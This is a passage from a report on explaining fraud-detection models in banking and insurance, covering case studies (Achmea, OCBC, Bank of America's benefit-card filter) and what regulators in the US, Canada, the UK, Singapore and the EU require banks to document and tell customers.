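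The model was often wrong, with an estimated error rate of 27.7%. Achmea trained it on about 40,000 policies with 49 features, and only 129 of the policies had a fraud label. If the error rate were the same for honest and fraudulent policies, the model would flag about 11,000 policies without a fraud label and 93 with one. Some of the 11,000 would be undetected frauds, since Achmea believed that as many as 5% of its policies were fraudulent, and a team would start with the highest scores. Even so, many of the explanations on the dashboards would have been for incorrect predictions.

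The first dashboard listed a policy's features in order of their contribution to the score. Beside each one, a curve showed how the score would change if that feature alone took other values. The second dashboard showed rules, which a program extracted separately for each policy:

1. Create artificial policies close to the real one and let the model label them.
2. Take the path that the real policy follows through each tree. With 50,000 trees, this gives up to 50,000 rules.
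3. Remove conditions from each rule one at a time, as long as its predictions for the artificial policies do not get much worse, and then delete duplicates.
4. Train another random forest to predict the labels from the rules that each artificial policy meets. Keep the rules that this forest relies on most.

The result appeared as a flow diagram, with bands leading from the predicted outcome to the rules and from the rules to their conditions. Wider bands marked more important rules or conditions. The screen also showed how faithfully the rules reproduced the model, because the simplification discards detail.

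Collaris and colleagues then compared the explanations for the insurance data and found that they emphasized different features. The features with the largest contributions did not have the steepest curves, and the most important rules used yet another set of features. Most of the curves were almost flat because the model relied on combinations of features, and changing any one feature had little effect on the score. The same would happen in the simple model from an earlier section that flags a payment when at least two of three conditions hold. If a payment meets all three, changing any one of them leaves the flag in place, so all three curves are flat, yet any two of the conditions form a correct rule.

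Five fraud experts who saw the results were very positive and preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. The disagreement between the explanations did not trouble them or the insurer's data scientists, who also trusted the explanations and did not question them even when the researchers prompted them to. The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment did notice random and irrelevant explanations, but contradictions between three plausible explanations seem much harder to spot, even with a measure of fidelity on the screen.

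The fraud experts also mistook the explanations for causes. Collaris and colleagues do not say how many of the five did so or what they concluded, so how common the error is cannot be determined from the report. But the report shows that specialists make this error about their own cases, which the experiments with volunteers could not establish.

At Achmea, missing values were sometimes recorded as a filler such as 9999, which pushed the model's thresholds to unrealistic values. A rule could then include the condition that the sickness had lasted less than 50 years. Every real sickness meets that condition, so it only separates policies with a recorded duration from policies without one. Like the cell site of 0 that misled Fawcett and Provost, the condition reflects how the data were recorded. An expert can catch it because 50 years is clearly unrealistic, but a filler of 30 days would have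 produced a believable threshold.

Collaris and colleagues write that the dashboards dramatically speed up the search for potential fraud, but they report no decision times and no count of frauds found with and without the dashboards. In the controlled tests with payment analysts, explanations slowed decisions. The experts' preference for rules is still useful to a bank choosing an explanation format, but it is not evidence that the rules were right.

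### Written summaries of money-mule alerts

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC and reports outcome figures for it. The system looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and quickly pass it on. A LightGBM model scores each customer on 280 features, most of which summarise transactions over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. A language model running on the bank's own hardware then uses the ten largest SHAP contributions to write a short summary of the warning signs for the analyst.

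The bank previously used threshold rules, such as a limit on the number of payments to new recipients within a few days. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* compares these rules with the new system on live alerts, after the new system had run for a month. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| Per month | Threshold rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
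| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| Alerts not confirmed | about 82 | about 33 |

By these figures, the bank confirmed about twice as many mules as before, with fewer than half as many wasted reviews. The paper reports a smaller headline result, 60% more adverse cases than existing reviews had found, without showing the calculation. The 60% may count only mules that no other review had caught, which would be a different quantity from the one in the table.

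Neither figure measures the effect of the summaries alone, since the bank replaced its rules with a model and added the summaries at the same time. Most of the gain probably came from the model, because it decides which customers reach an analyst before anyone reads a summary. Sending analysts better cases raises the confirmation rate even if the explanations don't help them.

The summaries could also have raised the confirmation rate without helping analysts find any more mules. A case counts as a success when an analyst confirms it, and the analyst decides after reading a summary of why the customer is suspicious. If the summaries led analysts to confirm 20 innocent customers as mules, the true rate would be 249 of 302, or 82%, but the bank would still report 89%. Confirmed cases also go back into the training data, so the next model would be trained on those 20 wrong labels.

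To separate the two effects, the bank could use the same model for all alerts and show summaries for a random half of them. Reviewers who had not seen the summaries would check the decisions in both halves. If the confirmation rate rose only in the half with summaries, their checks would show whether the summaries had helped analysts recognise mules or had only made them more willing to confirm alerts.

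Missed mules are harder to count because analysts can investigate only about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases the model scores each week. In tests on past data, the model found 81.6% of the mules among cases that somebody had reviewed, but the number of mules among the unreviewed cases is unknown.

#### What the summaries added

The bank first gave its analysts charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret because they had to know how the model defined its features. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the written summaries got analysts to adopt the system. The three analysts said they could now judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. They also valued summaries that pointed to "non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor", and cases in which little money had yet moved. They could watch such accounts for a few weeks,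 during which adverse activity often appeared.

These comments are good evidence that the analysts preferred text to charts. The watched accounts are more interesting, because activity on an account over the following weeks depends much less on the analyst's opinion of the summary. But the paper gives no figures for these accounts, and the model may have picked them out just as well without any text.

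In a test on 20 alerts, evaluators scored the summaries from the bank's chosen language model at 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness. The two other models the bank tried were less accurate. All three sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test does not show how convincing a summary would be about an innocent customer, the case where a persuasive text does the most harm.

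One published summary states that a customer has five open accounts and has "been around" for over 32 years, then suggests that this could indicate "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The bank had instructed the language model not to speculate beyond the data, but the attributions contain numbers of accounts and lengths of time and nothing about intent. An analyst confirmed this customer as a mule, but the same sentence would also fit an honest long-standing customer with five accounts.

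The paper similarly infers a possible cause from an attribution. Age was the most influential feature, with older customers getting higher scores, and the paper suggests that they may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules. That may be true, but the labels come from police seizure orders and earlier reviews, so older customers could also score higher because police and analysts had investigated them more often.

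A threshold rule would leave less room for this kind of story. An analyst can check a rule such as "more than 90 counterparties in 180 days" against the account, and the bank can count how many customers who meet it turn out to be mules. A summary written afresh for each customer has no comparable fraud rate. The bank could keep the summary and add a rule with its fraud rate, so that the analyst could compare the story with the outcomes of similar cases.

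### A readable filter that froze benefit accounts

In 2020, Bank of America used a few simple conditions to decide whether customers who reported theft were telling the truth. The customers held prepaid cards that the bank issued for unemployment benefits in 12 US states. During the pandemic, many more cardholders reported transactions they had not made, and the bank changed how it handled these reports. The main account is the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer finance law. Bank of America agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

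#### What triggered a freeze

On 28 September 2020 the bank began running every such report through a "Fraud Filter" with three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, so the customer would not get the money back. It also froze the account, so the cardholder could not use the benefits already in it or receive new ones.

The CFPB does not name the indicators. The first appears in the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025), from a lawsuit by California cardholders. It applied when a customer disputed a transaction made with a PIN and said the PIN had been compromised. In practice, a report of an unauthorised cash-machine withdrawal met the indicator automatically, and the bank denied the claim. The published order redacts much of the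 bank's reasoning and its description of the second indicator.

Bank of America had grounds for suspicion. The CFPB acknowledges in its press release *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* that a significant number of criminals were collecting benefits and filing false reports to get more money. But thieves were also stealing from people entitled to benefits, who had to report the theft to be repaid. A cardholder whose card and PIN had been copied met the first indicator by describing what had happened.

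Honest and dishonest reports of cash-machine theft both met the indicator, so an investigator could not use it to tell them apart. Suppose the bank received 10,000 such reports and 7,000 were false. The rule's fraud rate would be 70%, more than twice that of the three-condition rule in earlier sections, but the bank would still have denied the claims of 3,000 victims and frozen their accounts.

#### The missing investigation

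Before the change, the bank's investigation of a report could include comparing the withdrawal's location with the customer's home and usual transactions, reviewing cash machine footage, and contacting the customer. These steps could distinguish fraud victims from customers making false claims. The CFPB found that the bank stopped taking them for reports that met an indicator. In an internal presentation from that September, the bank acknowledged that findings of fraud "would require a detailed review of specific accounts" and called this unmanageable at such volumes.

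US law requires a bank to investigate in good faith and have a reasonable basis before it rejects a report of this kind. The CFPB concluded that the bank had wrongly rejected about 188,000 reports by relying on the filter alone. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 California reports that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Some of those earlier investigations may have been mistaken, but the bank overrode their results with a rule that ignored the individual case.

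The freeze did more damage than the rejected claim because it cut off people's income. Customers went weeks or months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars, so even a filter with few errors would have needed a quick way to correct them. For most of the period, however, Californians could get an account reopened only by proving their identity to the state's employment department, which had resolved only 1% of incoming calls in August 2020, the month before the filter started.

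#### What the regulators ordered

The CFPB prohibited the bank from rejecting these customers' reports, or freezing their accounts, "solely based on the results of an automated fraud filter". The bank must consider all relevant information, including its own records, and let customers try to verify their identity with the bank itself. It also had to repay the money it had wrongly denied, compensate people for the time they couldn't access their accounts, and pay a $100 million penalty. Customers who could document larger losses could apply for more compensation.

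The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the bank a further $125 million. The OCC (2022) also criticised the bank's operational processes, risk management and internal controls, and said its order required the bank to improve risk management and oversight. Hill (2026) reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the agency ended this order in June 2026.

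Before either regulator acted, a federal court in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) temporarily barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it investigated or resolved reports from California cardholders. The CFPB's later order is less strict. It forbids the bank from relying on the filter alone, so the bank could still use an indicator to choose which reports to investigate first.

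The lawsuit has yet to be decided at trial. The bank has argued that the cardholders have already received full compensation, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. In August 2026 the judge sent most of the claims to trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), a statement by a law firm for the cardholders, quotes the court as finding a genuine dispute over whether the bank acted with "malice or oppression".

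#### Why a readable rule was not enough

The filter's three indicators were the actual reason for each freeze, so the usual doubts about whether a rule faithfully explains a complex model don't apply. An employee who knew the indicators could have said exactly why any account was frozen, but even that explanation would have changed nothing for the customers.

The filter fully supported the first of the six claims that people may use a rule to support, which is that the case met the conditions. The bank acted as if this also established that the customer was lying and that a freeze was justified. Those conclusions needed evidence that the rule did not contain: how often such reports were false, what the individual records showed, and how a wrong freeze would harm someone living on the benefits.

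The case does not show that threshold rules are worse than statistical models, because a bank that froze accounts based on a fraud score without investigating would have had the same problem. The filter's accuracy also cannot be calculated from the regulators' documents, which give the number of customers harmed but not the share of flagged reports that were honest.

### What firms report about their own models

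Case reports come from institutions that chose to publish or that regulators investigated, so they don't show what is typical. Surveys cover more firms in less detail. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority as evidence that feature importance and SHAP are popular among British financial institutions. Of the survey's 118 respondents, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms said they understood models from outside suppliers less well than those they had built themselves.

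The survey covered all kinds of AI across finance, so the figures are not specific to fraud detection. Each firm gave one answer for what may be dozens of systems, and a model's developers may understand it far better than the analysts who review its alerts. A firm that reports using SHAP may show the results to every analyst, or its developers may look at them once before launch. The popularity of feature attributions is therefore weak evidence about what analysts see, and it doesn't show whether the explanations they see help them.

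Self-rated understanding is even weaker evidence. Achmea's fraud experts were confident in conflicting explanations, and in a survey they might well have said that they understood their model. Bank of America could have truthfully reported that it completely understood its filter, because the first indicator can be stated in one sentence. A more useful survey would ask firms how often they checked an explanation against the model, and how many of the customers they stopped turned out to be honest.

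## What supervisors ask banks to show about their models

Supervisors usually ask for records, tests and comparisons with real outcomes, not just a bank's assurance that it understands its model. Several have published what this material should contain. These publications are good evidence of what supervisors want to see, but not evidence that any explanation method works. They also differ in legal force. A New York regulation binds the institutions it covers, while the main US guidance on models is explicitly unenforceable.

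### The US guidance of April 2026

US banks organised model risk management around a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, also supersedes a 2021 statement on the models banks use to comply with money-laundering law.

The agencies write that the new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. However, a footnote adds that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if their models are unusually numerous or complex. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo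 *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that the 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but it referred to "supervisory expectations" and told banks to review each model at least once a year. The new guidance sets no interval for these reviews.

Examiners can still ask questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, may also question smaller banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

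#### Interpretability as one option

Under SR 26-2, a validator assesses a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense. The validator can examine the theory behind some models, but the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They don't mention interpretability elsewhere in the guidance, and they never use the word "explainability". They also don't name a method or set a minimum fidelity. A bank could therefore offer SHAP values, a surrogate tree or a set of anchors, or it could compare its model with a second one and offer no explanation.

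Previous US guidance was more explicit. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC told banks in its 2021 handbook on model risk to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The OCC withdrew that handbook when the new guidance appeared.

An explanatory rule can help a validator check two of the six claims from the start of the report. The first is that the model usually flags payments that meet the rule's conditions, which the rule's precision shows. The second is that changing those conditions would change the score. To show this, the validator has to run the model on altered payment histories, which often reveals more than precision does. If the score fell whenever the hourly count rose from five to eight, the model would probably have a defect, and a validator who looked only at the rule's 96% precision could easily miss it.

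Readable rules may also help people outside the modelling team. The agencies want business managers to question a model's assumptions, especially when its results are unexpected. They also want "effective challenge" from experts who are independent and influential enough to get the model changed. For example, a manager who cannot read a model's 500 trees might see a rule that treats a cell site of 0 as a sign of fraud, and could ask why it should be one.

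#### Outcomes and monitoring

The agencies also expect outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. For the invented rule, the relevant figure is the 30% fraud rate, not the 96% rule precision.

A bank does not observe the outcomes of payments it declined. The agencies let the form of the analysis depend on "data availability", but they do not discuss these missing outcomes or suggest approving some risky payments at random, as Stripe did. A bank could therefore follow the guidance in good faith and still measure its fraud model only on the payments it approved.

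Ongoing monitoring raises a different difficulty, because the fraud rate among payments that meet a rule can change while the rule's precision stays the same. Suppose criminals change their methods, and of the next 1,000 payments that meet the invented rule, 220 are fraudulent instead of 300. Chance would rarely move the rate by more than 3 percentage points, so the fall from 30% to 22% is probably real. But if the bank has not changed the model, it may still flag 960 of these payments, which keeps rule precision at 96%. After the bank retrains the model, the fraud rate might still be 30% while the new model flags only 800 of the 1,000 payments. Rule precision would then fall to 80%, and the rule would describe the model less accurately. The guidance calls for monitoring the model's performance. The agencies do not mention checking whether its explanations are still accurate, though that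 would be a sensible extension.

#### Causes and justified actions

SR 26-2 does not require a bank to show that a model's inputs cause the outcome. The agencies describe models as simplified representations of relationships among "observed characteristics, values, and events", which fits a model of associations. However, they warn that even a sound model carries high risk if people misuse it, and they advise further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. Using a fraud score to justify banning new devices would arguably be such an extension, because the bank would be treating a prediction as evidence about the effect of a policy.

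The guidance is only indirectly relevant to whether the bank was right to decline a particular payment. Under the guidance, banks should oversee more "material" models more closely, and a model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business it affects. A model that scores every card payment would affect a lot of business. But even a well-governed model can wrongly block an honest customer's payment, and a validation report can't establish whether a particular decline was correct because it assesses the model as a whole.

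### Which rules count as models

SR 26-2 covers only models, and it defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The word "complex" is new to the definition. The agencies exclude "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no such theory behind their design or use. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the exclusion in the 2021 statement was narrower. That statement exempted simple stand-alone tools that flag transactions on a single factor, and otherwise left banks to decide which of their anti-money-laundering systems were models.

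The agencies give no examples from fraud detection, so the following interpretations are inferences. An example rule is "decline if there are at least five payments in an hour, spending is over three times the daily average, and the device is less than a day old".

If an investigator wrote this rule from experience, it is probably not a model. The case is less clear if the investigator set the threshold at five because 99.2% of payments have a lower count, since that reason is statistical.

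If a program such as RIFF selected the same rule from labelled payments, the rule's design is based on statistics and the exclusion does not seem to apply. A bank could still argue that three yes-or-no conditions are neither complex nor a quantitative estimate. It would be safer to treat the learning program and its rules together as a model, because they can fail in the ways that validation is meant to detect. For instance, the training sample may be unrepresentative, or the program may have picked a rule that tested well by chance.

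If the bank uses the rule only to explain a score, the rule is one of the "interpretability measures", and the bank needs to validate the scoring model rather than the rule. A surrogate tree that produced the rule might count as a model in its own right, because it estimates scores statistically. If a manager starts using the rule to decline payments, the rule has a new purpose, and its precision as an explanation is not evidence that it suits that purpose.

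SR 26-2 covers a fraud score but not a language model's summary of it, because the agencies exclude generative AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a US bank copied OCBC's money-mule system, the guidance would cover the LightGBM model but not the text that analysts read. The agencies say banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls generative AI tools need, and they plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

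Two identical rules can therefore have a different status because of how they were made. A rule outside the guidance is still subject to other law. Bank of America's fraud filter used only three indicators, and the bank got into trouble over consumer law and poor controls. Consumer law and the need for adequate controls apply whether or not a filter counts as a model.

#### Classifying by consequences

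The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published in November, takes its title from the agency's new name for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative systems and to agents, meaning systems that can take actions themselves, and lists fraud detection among their uses. The framework suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight instead of its technical sophistication. In its example, an agent that follows simple rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

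Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, though it does indicate what examiners may consider. Explainability is one factor in classifying a use, along with customer impact and how easily the bank could reverse a decision. The OCC also acknowledges that an opaque system can make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or notice that it has broken a rule.

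One suggested control is a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. This is hard to apply to written summaries because an analyst can read a summary and confirm a money mule without checking the summary against the account. If the text exaggerated a SHAP value tenfold, as the language models in OCBC's tests occasionally did, the error would remain after the analyst approved the case. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, so a bank could sample summaries for such errors even when most are accurate.

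### New York's rule on detection scenarios

Part 504 of New York's financial regulations, as published by Justia, requires every institution it covers to maintain a programme that monitors transactions for possible money laundering. Institutions must also certify that they comply, as the title of WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) indicates. The law firm notes that the state softened its original proposal. The programme must be "reasonably designed", and the features the rule lists apply only "to the extent they are applicable".

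Part 504 concerns monitoring after a transaction has gone through, so it does not govern the split-second decision to decline a card payment. But it also covers scenarios for "other suspicious or illegal activities", and a pattern such as a rapid series of payments can matter both to this monitoring and to the system that declines payments. Part 504 applies to manual and automated monitoring, so a hand-written threshold rule that falls outside SR 26-2 can still be a main subject of a Part 504 review.

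Institutions have to document their current detection scenarios and "the underlying assumptions, parameters, and thresholds". For a rule such as "more than 90 counterparties in 180 days", the parameter is the 180-day window and the threshold is 90. The assumption might be that money mules deal with many strangers, while few honest private customers do. The institution must also keep analysing whether all of these remain relevant, so it should be able to explain why it chose 90 rather than 60. It would be a poor reason to have chosen 90 only because the explanation program's top bin started there.

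A complex model has no single threshold for the number of counterparties, only a cut-off on its score. Filing a few readable rules extracted from the model as its detection scenarios could badly misdescribe the system. The invented three-condition rule, for example, covers only 19.2% of the model's flags. A more accurate record would describe the model's features, training data and score cut-off, and include the extracted rules as an approximate summary, with the share of flags they cover. This is an inference from the wording of Part 504, which does not mention explanatory rules.

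The proposed rule would have required "easily understandable" documentation, but the final rule omits those words. The state therefore requires institutions to write down how their monitoring works, but the documentation doesn't have to be clear to a lay reader.

Other parts of the rule support the simplest of the six claims, that a transaction met the conditions. Institutions must test the programme before and after introducing it, including how it maps data and codes transactions, and must check that the data are accurate and complete. Fawcett and Provost's misleading cell sites were a fault of this kind. Institutions must also set out how staff investigate alerts, who decides what to do and how they record the decision. These records would help a supervisor reconstruct why the bank acted, but they can be complete even when the decision was bad.

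### The case for accepting less explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared guidelines on model risk from five countries, using the older US texts and a draft from Canada. They found that only a couple mentioned explainability. In the others it was implicit, for example in demands that managers understand a model well enough to challenge it. The views in the paper are their own, not those of the Bank for International Settlements.

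They also list five limitations of explanation methods. The last column below suggests how a bank could look for each problem in its explanatory rules, and is not from their paper.

| Limitation | Meaning | Possible check on a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output | Measure the share of flags the rule reproduces as well as its precision |
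| Instability | A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation | Repeat the search on the same payment and on close variants |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation may fail on a broader population | Recalculate precision on later payments and for different customer groups |
| No ground truth | Nobody has an accepted measure of correctness or completeness | Search for other rules with equally good figures |
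| Misleading interpretations | A wrong explanation can look plausible | Mix some deliberately wrong rules into a test with analysts |

The checks can reveal these problems but cannot remove all of them. For example, a bank that finds four equally good rules still has no standard for choosing the correct one.

Supervisory guidelines require more scrutiny of riskier models, and they count complexity towards a model's risk. Supervisors therefore ask for the most explanation of the models that are hardest to explain well, a result that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic.

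#### Different readers

Most guidelines do not distinguish between explanations for senior managers, consumers and regulators, although these readers need different things. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that auditors and supervisors should get fuller technical information than policyholders. They also describe how FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, staff or others. FINMA assessed what drives an application's results and how the application behaves under different conditions. In doing so, it came close to asking for evidence on the fourth claim, that changing the conditions would change the score.

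The paper repeats an estimate that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes at once. By that estimate, the 20 rules that RCProb typically needed are too many, while RIFF's shortest list for payments is well within the limit. Since no method suits everyone, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks may need several. This makes sense for validators, who have time to investigate why two methods disagree. Showing analysts several explanations is less clearly a good idea, since the fraud experts at Achmea did not question explanations that contradicted each other.

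#### Better performance in exchange for safeguards

Their most consequential proposal would let firms use some complex models that do not fully meet the standards for explainability. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and its shortfall in explainability would have to be limited. Developers could show the gain by testing the model against simpler ones in a range of scenarios.

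This argument fits fraud detection fairly well, because LightGBM caught much more payment fraud than the short rule lists in Martins and colleagues' tests. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note, citing a Canadian report, that complex models are not always more accurate, so a bank would have to compare the models on its own payments. It would also need reliable outcome data, because two models tested only on approved payments may look equally good even if one wrongly declines far more customers.

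In return for the flexibility, supervisors could require safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by outsiders
- continuous monitoring, with stricter controls on data
- more human oversight
- "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions

Human oversight may be the weakest of these safeguards for fraud. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, experienced analysts caught fewer than half of the frauds in the review band, with or without explanations. Adding a reviewer therefore does not guarantee that anyone will notice when an opaque model is wrong. A circuit breaker is more dependable, but a bank cannot stop handling payments while it repairs a model. It would need a fallback, and a tested list of operating rules is an obvious candidate.

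Supervisors can accept evidence that a model works as a partial substitute for knowing how it works. This is reasonable when they are judging the model as a whole. It is little help to someone who has to explain one declined payment, because a higher detection rate over a million payments doesn't explain why that payment was declined.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Other countries' current texts differ from SR 26-2 mainly in what they cover and when they apply.

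| | Status in December 2026 | Institutions | AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Issued April 2026, non-binding | Mainly banks above $30 billion | AI other than generative and agentic |
| Canada, E-23 | Final, takes effect 1 May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions | AI and machine learning |
| UK, SS1/23 | In force since May 2024 | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements | AI and machine learning |
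| Singapore, AI guidelines | Issued October 2026, takes effect in 2027 and 2028 | All financial institutions | All forms, including generative |

Canada's *Guideline E-23*, from the financial supervisor OSFI, covers explainability in the most depth. Its expectations grow with the size of the institution and the risk of the model. Its definition of a model includes "judgmental assumptions" that process data to generate results, so a hand-written fraud rule would probably count. The institution could exempt such a rule from most controls if the risk were negligible, but a rule that automatically declines payments would hardly qualify.

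OSFI added material on explainability after firms asked for it during the consultation. Before building a model, the owner should consider how explainable it needs to be and whether a "black box" needs other controls. The developer's requirements can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. An independent reviewer may then check that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". At launch, the institution gives the explanations to the people who need them.

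The guideline lets each institution decide what "appropriately" means, so a bank could set a low standard and meet it. But it would have to set the standard before launch, which makes it harder to choose an explanation later because it looks good. OSFI also expects an inventory that records the approved uses and limitations of each model that carries more than negligible risk. A bank could state there that its explanatory rules cover 19.2% of flags and that nobody may use the rules to decline payments. Like Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, OSFI allows firms to approve a model with known weaknesses if they have measures to compensate for them.

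The British statement comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a current expectation "with enforcement bite". The Bank of England's *PS6/23* summarises the proposals behind it, which set out five principles and made a suitable senior manager responsible for the whole framework. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the PRA defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and treats a lack of it as one source of complexity.

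A threshold rule is non-technical. But if a bank lowered its model's complexity rating because a readable rule accompanied each score, it would be rating the explanation instead of the model. The model would be no easier to understand, and the rule might describe its workings poorly.

In October 2025, the PRA held two meetings with 21 firms and asked in its slides whether frameworks under the statement were sufficient for AI (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Explainability was among the topics. Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England described a separate series of roundtables in a letter to the Chancellor, reporting that most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The participants came from firms that such rules would bind, so their answer is better evidence of what the industry wants than of whether the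 current framework works.

Singapore's guidelines have the widest scope. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, dates them to 7 October 2026. The parts on oversight and risk management systems apply a year later, and those on controls over a model's life cycle apply in October 2028. Because the guidelines include generative AI, they would cover both the score and the written summary in a system like OCBC's, whereas SR 26-2 does not cover both. The summaries would still be difficult to assess. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Singapore authority's 2024 finding that the field lacked established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI.

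### Models from outside suppliers

Many of these demands assume that the bank can examine its model, but a bank that buys its fraud scores may have no access to the code or training data. Supervisors differ on how much allowance to make for this. The strictest of the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed was from the United Arab Emirates, where a firm must not consider an outside model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Japan's guidelines allow validation to rely on the best information available where necessary. Under the old US guidance, banks might need to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how the output responds to changes in the inputs.

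SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may withhold proprietary material. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still want banks to understand a supplier's model, including its design, development data and performance, and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. They no longer explicitly ask for a contingency plan in case the supplier fails. Sullivan & Cromwell advise banks that depend heavily on suppliers to think carefully before dropping these plans.

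A bank that receives only a score for each payment can still test some claims about an explanatory rule. It can count how many payments that meet the rule's conditions score high enough to be flagged, and later how many turn out to be fraudulent. It cannot find out how a payment would have scored if there had been four payments in the hour, unless the supplier lets it submit altered histories. If the supplier calculates the hourly count from its own records, only the supplier can run that test.

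## What customers must be told about an automated fraud decision

A supervisor can ask a bank for test results and validation reports, but a customer whose payment fails may get one line on a screen. What else the law requires the bank to tell the customer depends on whether it declined a payment, froze an account or closed one. This section uses the invented payment from earlier sections as the example for all three. It is the sixth payment in an hour, on a card with spending at four times its daily average, from a device the bank first saw two hours ago.

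### A declined payment

EU payment law sets the shortest deadline. Under Article 79 of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a provider that refuses a payment order must notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. It must do this at the earliest opportunity, and no later than the deadline for carrying out the payment, which is usually the end of the next business day. The duty does not apply where another law forbids the disclosure. PSD2, which takes effect through national laws, still governs refusals in December 2026 because its planned replacement does not apply yet.

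The directive does not define what counts as a reason, so a bank might send only "security check failed", which does little to help a customer correct a factual mistake. If an app update made a customer's old phone look new, the customer can get the record corrected only after learning that the device mattered. The simplest of the six claims, that the payment met the conditions, is the useful one for this purpose. Article 79 binds only payment providers, so when a shop's own model rejects an order before any bank sees it, the customer has to rely on data-protection law.

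Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which companies must respect even if the customer never invokes it. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise, so a bank cannot claim an exemption merely because its purpose is to prevent fraud.

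The case, usually known as SCHUFA, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that only its clients made decisions. The CJEU held that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Lenders did so here, since they refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender would generally not have the information to give one.

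The SCHUFA ruling concerns credit scores, but many banks also buy fraud scores from outside suppliers. If a bank automatically declines every payment that scores above the supplier's cut-off, the supplier's score determines the result, just as SCHUFA's did. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data-protection authority pointed out in response to the ruling that AI systems often do preparatory work similar to that of credit agencies. The argument for applying the ruling to fraud scores is therefore strong, though the judgment does not settle the question.

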